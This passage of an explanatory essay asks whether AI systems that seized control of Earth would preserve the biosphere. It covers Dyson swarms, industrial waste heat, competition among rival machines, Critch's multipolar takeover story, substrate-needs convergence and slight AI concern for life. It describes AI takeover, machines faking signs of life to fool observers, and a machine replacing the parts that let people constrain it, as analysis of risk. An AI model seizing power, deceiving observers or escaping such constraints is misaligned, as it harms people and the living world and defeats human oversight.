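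Cooling is less of an obstacle than it seems. A data centre in space has no air to carry its heat away, so it must radiate the heat as infrared light. A panel at 20 °C loses about 633 watts per square metre after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.6 square kilometres of panels. Forethought expects cooling equipment to account for only 2 to 5% of the total cost, though nobody has flown such lightweight radiators on this scale.

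Repairs are a bigger problem. About 9% of AI chips fail each year in one large cluster on Earth, where technicians can replace them. At that rate, a data centre in orbit with no technicians would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. Robots might eventually do the repairs, but they would need spare parts, which for now come from Earth, as do the satellites, the rockets and their fuel. A civilisation could therefore run most of its computers in orbit and still depend on mines and chip factories on the ground.

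That dependence would last until machines could make everything they needed from lunar or asteroid materials. Until then, moving computers into space would mean fewer power stations on Earth but more launch sites and rocket factories.

Soares's point also applies here. A preference for space would not stop machines from using Earth as well, just as people who move to cities still farm the countryside. The reply is stronger while machines have a limited number of solar panels, because each panel they put where a forest stands could produce several times as much power in orbit. If launching is cheap, they have no reason to cover the forest until they run out of better places, which for solar power might not happen until collectors surrounded the Sun.

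### What if collectors surrounded the Sun?

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of collectors that together catch much or all of a star's light. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) describes a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn about half its mass into mirrors, which they would place around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Each batch of mirrors would power the making of the next, so the work would speed up. The machines would finish in 31 years, moving most of the material in the last four.

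Sunlight on Earth would fall with little warning. Drescher calculates that it would hardly change for the first 27 years and fall by a few per cent in the next year. Nearly all the remaining sunlight would disappear over the last two or three years, and photosynthesis would stop.

Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. Whether they froze would depend on where the swarm sent its heat. If the collectors radiated all the energy they caught evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared. The planet might then stay warm, but plants would die because they can't use infrared for photosynthesis.

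Machines could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. Drescher suggests that each collector move aside when it passes between Earth and the Sun, and calculates that this would sacrifice only about 5 parts in ten billion of the swarm's output. His calculation treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. For light from its whole face to reach us, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. That is 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm, about 30,000 times Drescher's figure.

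Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and extra collectors further out could catch it. They would bring the loss back towards 4.5 parts in ten billion, but machines would have to build them. Without the extra collectors, the lost light would be worth 14 times as much as the backup, even to machines with no vault.

The collectors could let sunlight through without moving aside. A flat mirror edge-on to the Sun blocks almost no light, so each collector could turn edge-on as it entered the gap and turn back about five hours later.

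Drescher also proposes leaving a permanent empty band around the plane of Earth's orbit, so that the mirrors would need no engines or sensors. Allowing for the Sun's width, this band would take up about 0.7% of the swarm. But anything that orbits the Sun freely either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice on every circuit. To keep out of the band, the mirrors would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight, which they could do only if they weighed no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design weigh nearly 4 kilograms per square metre.

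Even with a gap, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out, Earth would get its normal sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared from the swarm. Doubling the energy Earth receives would warm it by roughly 50 °C, and probably more once extra water vapour had strengthened the greenhouse effect. To prevent this, machines would have to direct the swarm's heat away from Earth, for example by keeping flat radiators edge-on to the planet.

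Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would trap heat. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a calculation by the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters that a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 °C. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Machines that could otherwise capture all of the Sun's power would have to give up 96% of it to stay within that limit, about two billion times what Earth receives.

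The gap that gave up the least sunlight would therefore also be the most complicated, because trillions of mirrors would have to turn on schedule and radiators would have to point away from Earth. Drescher points out that the gap would need constant upkeep, because broken collectors would drift into it and gradually darken Earth. Machines would have to continue that upkeep for as long as they wanted the biosphere.

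Keeping only people would take much less energy than sparing the biosphere. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, which is 2 parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Even if growing their food under lamps took a thousand times as much energy, the total would be 2 parts in a trillion. If people trained to restart the machines had the one-in-four chance of success suggested earlier, they would be worth about 5 parts in ten billion even to machines with two vaults. On these numbers, machines that wanted a backup would move some people into artificial habitats and take the sunlight that now falls on the forests.

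## Could machines destroy the biosphere without choosing to?

Machines might all agree that life was worth keeping and still kill most of it, just as people who burn coal for heat help melt glaciers they would rather keep. This could happen if the side effects of industry grew faster than the machines' efforts to limit them. It could also happen if each machine feared that limiting its own industry would let rivals overtake it.

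### How much waste heat can the Earth take?

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and gives off the same amount as infrared light. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates that away too. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a formula that amounts to

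$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1 + \frac{P}{P_S}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

Here T<sub>0</sub> is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvins (15 °C), P is the heat that industry adds, and P<sub>S</sub> is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The exponent is a quarter because an object's radiation increases with the fourth power of its temperature.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or 1/6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The greenhouse gases people have released add nearly 70 times as much heat as this energy use does. But energy use has grown by about 2% a year during the industrial era, which doubles it every 35 years. The table shows what would happen if it kept doubling at that rate and none of the energy came from sunlight.

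| Warming | Heat added, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 6 | 210 | About half the warming people have caused so far |
| 6 °C | 9% | 9 | 320 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 °C | 18% | 10 | 350 | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 42 °C | 72% | 12 | 420 | The planet starts to lose its water to space |

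The 6 °C limit comes from models in which the loss of one species can cause the loss of others that depend on it. If machine industry doubled every year, it would reach that limit in nine years.

The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. By the usual estimate, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. At that rate, absorbing 1% more sunlight would warm it by nearly 2 °C.

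Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but dark panels absorb some light that the planet would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even perfectly efficient panels could add up to 30% as much heat as those sources for the same output. Covering the whole planet with black panels would warm it by about 27 °C and leave no light for plants.

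If Lovelock was right that machines could not tolerate much more than 50 °C either, they would have to stop expanding their industry at about the twelfth doubling, but by then most wildlife would have been in danger for three doublings. They might also overshoot by accident, because the deep oceans take many centuries to warm fully. Machines whose industry doubled every year would at first see only a small part of the warming they were causing.

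But machines could do this calculation in advance and move their heaviest industry into space, or put up sunshades. Waste heat also stops as soon as the industry does, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. A single well-informed ruler that wanted to keep life could therefore prevent this disaster. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, lists waste heat among the things that could kill survivors of the takeover, but the ruler in its scenario does not care about them.

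### What else would growing industry damage?

Industry can run out of fresh water before the planet overheats. Many power stations and data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and each kilogram evaporated carries away about 2.4 million joules. If people shed all their waste heat this way, they would evaporate about 260 cubic kilometres of water a year. The world's rivers carry roughly 40,000 cubic kilometres a year, so industry would need more than their entire flow before it had doubled eight times. Machines could use seawater or air instead, but a factory beside a river would probably use the river first because it is cheaper.

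Mining causes a similar problem. Copper ore contains so little copper that producing a tonne of metal usually leaves at least 99 tonnes of waste rock, some of which leaks acid and poisonous metals into streams. People mine about 22 million tonnes of copper a year. If production doubled nine times, copper mining alone would leave over a trillion tonnes of waste a year, about the dry weight of all living things.

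Roads and power lines do damage out of proportion to the land they cover, because they divide habitats into small pieces. About 70% of the world's remaining forest already lies within a kilometre of an edge, where it is drier, windier and easier for invasive species to reach. No single road destroys a forest, so a forest may be lost without anyone ever having to decide whether to keep it.

Pollution makes people ill, which gives them a warning that machines would lack. Smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. Will Petillo argues in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that humanity has some hope of not ruining its environment because doing so would destroy humanity too, whereas machines have no such built-in restraint. Machines that wanted to keep life could install sensors everywhere, but they would have to know what to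 measure.

### Would machines want to get rid of oxygen and water?

Oxygen and moisture corrode metal. NACE International, an association of corrosion engineers, estimated in 2016 that corrosion costs about 3.4% of the world's economic output. In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody should build self-sufficient AI, includes "low oxygen and water" among the conditions that suit machines.

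But removing oxygen from the whole atmosphere would be an enormous task. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use only about 0.1% of it. It would be much easier to seal the machines away from oxygen. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed steel tube containing 864 servers and dry nitrogen off the Orkney Islands. Over two years, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The engineers suspected that the nitrogen helped, as did having no people around to bump into the equipment.

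Boxes won't protect bridges or mining trucks, but paint and stainless steel protect them fairly well. A machine that removed oxygen from the whole atmosphere would also be using its own resources to protect its rivals' equipment. Preventing corrosion is therefore a weak motive for removing oxygen. It matters mainly if oxygen falls for some other reason, because machines would then have less reason to restore it.

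### Why might rivals clear what they all want to keep?

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. A living backup is a public good for machines if the civilisation it rebuilds would serve all of them to some extent. Each machine would then prefer that the others carry the burden of keeping it.

Suppose 20 rivals each control a twentieth of the biosphere. A rival gains 1 by clearing its share, but each clearing weakens the backup, so every rival loses 0.5, including the one that did it. Each rival is therefore 0.5 better off if it clears its share, whatever the others do. But if all 20 clear their shares, each gains 1 and loses 10 (20 × 0.5), which leaves it 9 worse off than if nobody had cleared anything.

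The danger in this example comes from dividing the biosphere among owners who each bear too little of the loss, even though all of them understand the harm and care about life. A single owner of all 20 shares would clear nothing, because it would gain 1 and lose 10 from each clearing. Even an owner of three shares would stop, since it would lose 1.5 each time to gain 1.

The same reasoning changes the backup formula. A single ruler should keep the biosphere if hrg > c. Now suppose that n equal rivals each hold an equal share of the land and would each get an equal share of whatever the backup saved. A rival that spared its land would bear the whole cost of doing so but get only 1/n of the benefit, so it should spare the land only if

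$$\frac{hrg}{n} > c$$

With the invented numbers from earlier, a living backup was worth ten parts in ten billion to machines with one vault, while leaving the Earth its sunlight meant giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion. A single ruler or two rivals would keep the biosphere, but three rivals would clear it.

Competition can also eliminate rivals that put other goals ahead of power. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on keeping its people comfortable. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and may eventually conquer the first. A country that spent its resources on protecting forests would face the same threat.

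### Could an economy of machines do this without a plan?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how such competition might unfold. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and power begin to trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. Each firm's aim is, roughly, to maximise production. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, and by the time they realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

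Critch tells the story several ways, with engineers losing their jobs before managers, or with banks automating instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce does not depend on who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company might achieve little, because another would take its place. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) compares a self-sufficient AI industry to the oil industry, but expects the AI industry to act much faster.

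In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gives a 44% chance that industry will cause human extinction in this way in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. He expects the causes to be pollution, resource depletion, war, or all three. The figure is his personal judgement. In his scenario, the oxygen would last far longer than the farmland or the water.

One objection is that a firm run faithfully for its owners could join the same network, produce just as efficiently, and spend its profits on what the owners want, including clean rivers. This works if firms can compete at full strength first and pay for nature afterwards, but not if the competition itself does the damage, because a firm that leaves a river clean has higher costs than one that pollutes it. Governments now deal with this by making every firm follow the same rules, but in Critch's story countries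 relax their rules to attract business.

### Would machines evolve to destroy life?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Ellen think that even a single well-meaning AI would eventually destroy the biosphere. They call their argument substrate needs convergence, and Ellen explains it in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A self-sufficient AI has to keep making new parts and learning new code, and these will vary in ways that nobody planned. Some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead factories to make more of them. Those variants will spread whether or not the AI wants them to, and gradually make the planet more suitable for machines. But machines and living things need different conditions. Making a silicon chip, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400 °C.

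Ellen compares these variants to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats and breeds in the cats that eat them. The rat's far greater intelligence does not protect it. Landry estimates that machine evolution would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, because machines can copy code instantly and make new parts within months.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, states that a self-sufficient AI compatible with life is impossible in principle. Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. Both sides agree that the crux is the fifth step, which is that preserving an AI's goals would take more control than any system could ever have.

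Critics doubt this step because engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates by spending extra on safety, and a more intelligent engineer should do better. One critic suggests that a large population of identical AIs could keep inspecting each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. If each inspector missed one harmful change in a thousand, and four inspectors made independent mistakes, all four would miss one in a trillion.

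Ellen replies that such checks work for software that stays the same, whereas a learning system keeps changing in ways its original safeguards did not anticipate. Inspection would also favour harmful variants that were hard to detect, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that near-identical AI agents can all make the same mistake with high confidence, and their agreement looks exactly like a successful check. Four identical inspectors would not make independent mistakes, so the one-in-a-trillion figure would be far too low.

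These replies show that control could fail, but not that it must. Without a proof, the 500-year estimate is a guess. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted in *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, thinks the argument needs a simple mathematical model before anyone can analyse it rigorously. When a reader asked for the proof of the fifth step, a defender answered that people would have to understand the overall argument first.

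Another critic says that machines could leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answers that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some would stay, and they would have the planet's resources to themselves. That is a good answer if the machines act independently, but unlike an invasive species, they might have a government that could make them all leave. The same critic cites India, which still has many cows because most Hindus choose not to eat them. Ellen objects that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old and that cows and people need nearly the same environment. But 4,000 years is eight times as long as Landry expects the biosphere to last.

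Natural selection among machines therefore seems a real threat to the biosphere, though not certain to destroy it. The threat would be greatest where many independent machines competed, which is also where the public-good problem is worst.

### How well have people looked after the biosphere?

Humans are the only example we have of a technological civilisation sharing a planet with other life. They have more reason than machines to protect that life, because they depend on it for food, water and air, and they have known for decades that they are damaging it.

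In 2019, IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported that people had significantly altered 75% of the land surface and destroyed more than 85% of the world's wetlands since 1700. It estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction, many within decades. In 2025, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found that humanity had crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits beyond which serious and lasting damage to the Earth's life-support systems becomes more likely.

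Fishing shows that knowledge and self-interest may not be enough to protect a resource. The cod off Newfoundland had fed people for almost 500 years when Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Stocks had fallen to about 1% of their earlier level, and roughly 30,000 people lost their jobs. The commercial fishery stayed closed for 32 years. Each crew would have been better off if everyone had caught less, but a crew that cut its own catch would mostly have left more fish for the others.

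Agreements to protect nature have sometimes worked. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Bans on hunting also let the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic recover from about 450 to about 25,000. Even net forest loss has slowed, from 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 4.1 million a year from 2015 to 2025.

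The ozone treaty had unusual advantages. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a modest cost. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. Cheating could be detected, too. In 2018, instruments picked up new emissions of a banned chemical, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Climate agreements have achieved less, partly because fossil fuels are harder to replace and nearly every industry uses them. Land, energy and metal would be at least as central to a machine economy as fossil fuels are to ours.

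### Would machines coordinate better than people?

Machines might be better than people at keeping promises. People can't inspect each other's intentions, but AI systems might show each other their code, or jointly build another system to enforce a treaty. In the example with 20 rivals, a fine of just over 0.5 would be enough to stop every rival from clearing its share. If the enforcer caught only one clearing in ten, the fine would have to be more than 5. A treaty protecting forests would be easier to enforce than many others, because satellites can detect clearing.

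This assumes that each machine can prove that it is running the code it shows and has no hidden copies running something else. The treaty would also have to come early. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning, but an industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would cause 6 °C of warming in nine years. Machines can negotiate faster than people, but that speed would also help any machine that wanted to clear its land before the treaty took effect.

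Rivals might also coordinate without sparing the biosphere. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a war, they agree to divide the planet into three sectors, and each then fills its own as quickly as it can. The agreement protects only the organisations, because they did not want it to protect anything else.

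A single ruling machine would not need treaties, because it would bear every loss itself. It would also have no rivals to outgrow, so it could wait. But it would first have to win control without a war that wrecks the biosphere, and then keep control of all its parts for as long as it wants life to last. Critch thinks a single AI could cover the Earth with factories just as three could, though competition makes that outcome more likely.

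A single machine ruler would have one more reason than rival machines to keep life as a backup. If it ran everything on copies of itself, it could lose everything to one flaw, whereas rivals with different designs could partly back each other up. A single ruler would also be best able to protect the biosphere, but it would do so only if it valued life more than what it could make from the land, the sunlight and the rock underneath.

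## Would trade, reputation or moral concern protect the biosphere better?

On the invented numbers from earlier, keeping life as a backup is worth at most about a billionth of what the machines could achieve if they have one vault, and far less if they have two. They might also hold back because property law stops them from taking people's land, because they want to impress another powerful civilisation, or because they care about living things. Any of these reasons could protect people without protecting forests and oceans.

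### Could people own nature and protect it?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what machines value than about whether they obey the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain the idea by analogy with retirees, who keep their savings although the young could band together and take them. Machines might similarly let humanity retire on a small share of the world's wealth. Hanson hopes that machines will need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will cover people.

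People could need only a small share of a machine economy to pay for looking after nature. If machines made the world economy a thousand times larger and people kept a thousandth of it, people would have as much income as they have now. In 2020, Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated that the world was spending $124 to $143 billion a year on protecting nature, and would have to spend $722 to $967 billion a year to reverse its decline. The highest figure is about 1% of world output, so people could afford it if costs stayed near today's.

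Land might not stay that cheap. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that other people's richer descendants might outbid one's own for scarce things such as land with a sea view. People who already owned a forest could keep it by refusing to sell, but they would have to keep refusing as the machines' offers grew, and if one generation sold, the forest could be lost. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. Similarly, American landowners can already sign away the right to build on their land permanently, which binds every later owner.

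Ownership also leaves large gaps. Nobody owns the high seas, which make up nearly two thirds of the ocean. Owning a forest gives no obvious claim to the sunlight on its way there, so a swarm of solar collectors could darken the planet without trespassing on anyone's land. Some countries have tried giving rights to nature. Ecuador did so in its 2008 constitution, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to speak for it. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2025 AI conference, suggests that language models could represent animals and ecosystems in court. Legal rights would protect nature only if the machines obeyed the courts.

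Machines might obey the law among themselves and still exclude everyone else from its protection. European settlers in North America enforced property law with each other while taking land from Indigenous peoples. Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated in 2021 that these peoples had lost nearly 99% of their historical land in what is now the United States. Hanson does not seem to expect much for wildlife. He writes that wild animals don't obey laws and make poor partners, and that people like them less than they claim to.

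### Would machines gain by trading?

The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 baskets in an hour, while a person can make one chip or ten baskets. To make a basket, the machine gives up one chip, but the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the machine buys the person's baskets for half a chip each, both are better off.

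The principle doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on. An hour's work in this example earns five chips, but if the land that grows the person's food could power another machine, the land's rent might rise far above those earnings. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but engines took over much of their work, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained. Clark observes that a low enough wage would have kept every horse in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

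Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the argument from trade also assumes that machines could not, or would not, eliminate people and build better trading partners in their place. They add that people already clear forests to make room for houses. Trade would protect a forest less than a human worker because a forest can't negotiate.

Even machines that respected property could trick people into a series of bad trades that left them with almost nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that law would need strong enforcement, and that the enforcers would have to include AIs with the right values. If so, law can't replace good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, a reply to Hanson, adds that you would gain far more from a world economy devoted to pleasing you than from trading with it. A coral reef can't trade at all, so it would depend even more on the AIs' values.

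### Would anyone reward machines for sparing life?

Machines might behave well in case someone more powerful was watching. In 2023 the economist James Miller and three colleagues published an open letter asking future AIs not to destroy humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it as *epistle to the successor*, adding a plea for the rest of the biosphere. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in AI training data, but admits that the attempt is probably quixotic.

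Aliens might judge whether to trust Earth's machines by how the machines had treated weaker beings. Hanson and colleagues have proposed that some civilisations spread rapidly through space, but are so rare and so young that their light has not reached us. If so, Earth's machines might meet one within hundreds of millions of years.

Some of Chakrabarti's arguments cover all life. For example, microbes might have spread between planets long ago, in which case aliens could be distant relatives of everything alive on Earth and might resent its destruction. Other arguments cover only people. A machine that sends copies of itself to distant stars can't control them closely, and they may develop goals of their own. By sparing the people who made it, the machine would help establish a norm against destroying one's creators, which might one day protect it from those copies. The norm gives the machine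 no reason to spare other species, because they didn't create it.

The watchers might also be running the world as a simulation to test the machine. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that someone will take everything away from it if it destroys life, and a probability q that someone will do the same if it spares life, perhaps because they want a more ruthless machine. It should then spare life if

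$$p - q > c$$

where c is the cost of sparing life, as before. If sparing life meant losing only the Earth's sunlight, p would have to exceed q by less than a billionth. But nobody knows which of the two is larger. The best argument for restraint is option value, since a machine that was unsure could wait and learn more.

How much this reasoning would influence a machine also depends on how the machine makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action that will cause the best results. A machine that followed this theory would spare life only if it expected some benefit in return, such as an alliance with aliens, and would stop when the benefit ended.

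Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. This would give a machine reason to spare life if restrained machines tended to survive meetings with aliens, but to destroy it if ruthless machines tended to win.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. If the machine decides to clear weaker beings out of its way, it should expect similar machines elsewhere to decide the same, and one of those might be stronger. This is the machine's strongest reason for restraint, provided that enough other machines reason as it does.

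### Could machines fake a good reputation?

A reputation for kindness is more valuable if earning it takes a large sacrifice. Keeping a few thousand people in a shelter would use almost none of a machine's resources, so it would be weak evidence of the machine's character. Sparing the whole biosphere would be more convincing because the machine would have to give up more. In this respect, reputation is a better reason to keep forests and oceans than the need for a backup, which a small human population could meet.

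However, sparing a species would improve a machine's reputation only if observers cared about that species. Countries do sometimes judge each other by how they treat wild animals. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling in the Antarctic and won in 2014, though few governments have ever gone to court to protect beetles. Japan stopped hunting whales in the Antarctic five years after the ruling, but it still kills them in its own waters.

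Faking the evidence might also take fewer resources than sparing life. Distant observers could not tell whether people were happy or whether machines had forced them to smile. Signs of life would not be much harder to fake. In the 1960s Lovelock proposed searching for life on other planets by examining their air. Oxygen and methane destroy each other, so a planet with plenty of both probably has something that keeps replacing them. But if all life on Earth died, the oxygen would last for millions of years. Machines could keep methane at its present level by releasing about 600 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the natural gas people already extract. Visitors would be harder to fool, especially if they had been picking up Earth's radio signals since before the machines took over.

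Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs might not need reputations, because they could inspect each other's code or redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy. One answer is that an AI that shows its code to a stranger reveals its weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it false code in return. A machine could show visitors a living planet as evidence that it can be trusted, without taking that risk. This answer is reasonable for a first meeting, but an alien AI that cared only whether Earth's machines would keep a bargain might ignore how they had treated other species.

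Soares also doubts that aliens would pay for humans in particular, when they could spend their resources on so much else. He allows that a machine might scan human brains before killing people, in case aliens later want to buy the scans. Likewise, a machine that hoped to sell Earth's species to aliens could store genomes and frozen cells without keeping forests alive.

### How much would a machine have to care?

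A machine that valued living things for their own sake would not need a reward for protecting them. Christiano argues that very slight concern could be enough to save people, because killing them would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. A trillionth of the world's economic output is about $100 a year. He points out that humanity would spend much more than that on goals ranging from preserving the environment to treating fictional characters well.

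Deutz and colleagues estimate that people already spend more than a thousandth of world output on protecting nature. A machine could care a million times less and still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources. The spending figure somewhat overstates how much people care about nature for its own sake, since part of the money protects water and fish that they use themselves.

To compare concern with the backup argument, let m be the share of everything it could achieve that a machine would give up to keep life for its own sake. It should then spare the biosphere if

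$$hrg + m > c$$

For machines with two vaults, the backup term hrg was two parts in a trillion. An m of one billionth would be 500 times as large, enough to offset the loss of Earth's sunlight and nearly three years of delay, and it would not shrink if the machines built a third vault.

Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate how likely such concern is. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gives an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would pay them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough:

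- The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay.
- They might be in an industrial race that they couldn't stop.
- They might never get round to it, just as people and companies neglect their smallest priorities.

Multiplying the two figures gives about a 70% chance that slight concern would exist and save people from the machines' industry. Greenblatt still expects about half of humanity to die, partly because AIs might kill many people while taking over. In reply, a reader put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and attributed most of that to possible trade with aliens.

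These odds are for human survival, and a machine could save people without saving nature. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

| What the machine keeps | Cost, as a share of its resources | What happens to forests and oceans |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds copied onto computers | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Machines can destroy them |
| People in shelters | More than copied minds, less than the whole Earth | Machines can destroy them |
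| The Earth without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than a billionth | Most survive |

A machine that cared only about keeping people alive would have no reason to spend the extra resources needed to preserve the biosphere. It might do so if it also cared about what people want, since many of them want forests and oceans. Christiano has this more generous concern in mind when he observes that people care, at least a little, about actual cows getting what cows want. This concern could extend to any animal with preferences. A kelp forest has no preferences, so it would matter only for the sake of the animals that live in it and the people who love it.

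### Is slight concern likely?

In a transcribed question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would have to care only very slightly to spare us. But he thinks making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely, just as a program that behaved like Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time would still need all of Windows 11's code.

The analogy works if engineers have to write concern into an AI deliberately. Christiano replies that people evolved to be at least a little kind to weaker creatures without anyone intending it. AI systems learn from text by people who are often kind, and training rewards them for behaving kindly, so they might also pick up some concern by accident. Yudkowsky believes that human kindness had unusual causes, such as living in groups whose members needed to trade favours. Christiano thinks a long list of separate causes makes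 kindness look less like a fluke. Humans are the only species on Earth that has built AI, so we can't tell how often minds as capable as ours turn out kind.

Another objection is more worrying for wild nature. Yudkowsky and Soares's essay *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that an AI could have slightly human-like preferences in many ways, most of which would not give people even a slightly nice future. Soares has explained that an AI might care about something that resembles what we care about, and then find a better way of getting it. A machine that liked birdsong might replace the birds with loudspeakers. If it liked greenery, it might cover the continents with one hardy grass. Even if a real forest needed few resources, such a machine would rather use them for its substitute.

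### Could designers build in concern for nature?

If people deliberately handed the planet over to machines, they would have time to choose the machines' values. Most proposals for such values focus on human interests, but some include nonhumans. One contribution to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) calls for AI principles to recognise the intrinsic value of nonhumans, and suggests a version that includes the natural environment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI developers to weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, which would protect ecosystems only indirectly.

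*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* proposes "Biospheric AI", which would follow a rule against harming the biosphere. One argument for the rule is that AI should not harm people, and people depend on the biosphere. That is a good reason for caution today, but it would fail if people died out or lived in shelters with food grown under lamps. The other main argument is that the biosphere may have moral rights of its own. This argument would still apply without people, but the paper does not establish that the biosphere has such rights.

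The rule also needs a definition of harm, and the paper suggests measuring it by the drop in how many living beings natural systems can support. Since nearly all living things are microbes, a machine that followed this literally might let every whale die as long as bacteria flourished.

A more ambitious version would make the AI depend on nature by linking its body to natural cycles, so that damaging them would stop it from working. But a machine that wanted to survive would then have a reason to replace the vulnerable parts, much as Lovelock's cyborgs might eventually replace organic life, so the link would last only if the machine also valued it.

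The paper acknowledges that such an AI might kill people because they were destroying the biosphere, but argues that the same rule could protect people, since they are part of the biosphere. This is not very reassuring, because the paper also holds that killing need not harm the biosphere if natural cycles continue, and those cycles ran for billions of years before people existed.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests a different safeguard. He thinks a superintelligent AI could be humble, like a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than any student but accepts that a student may be right. It could also be cautious, testing small changes first, and multilateral, seeking others' approval before it acts. A humble AI would not act on its own calculation if 99% of others disagreed, though a powerful agent following ordinary rules for maximising good outcomes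 might.

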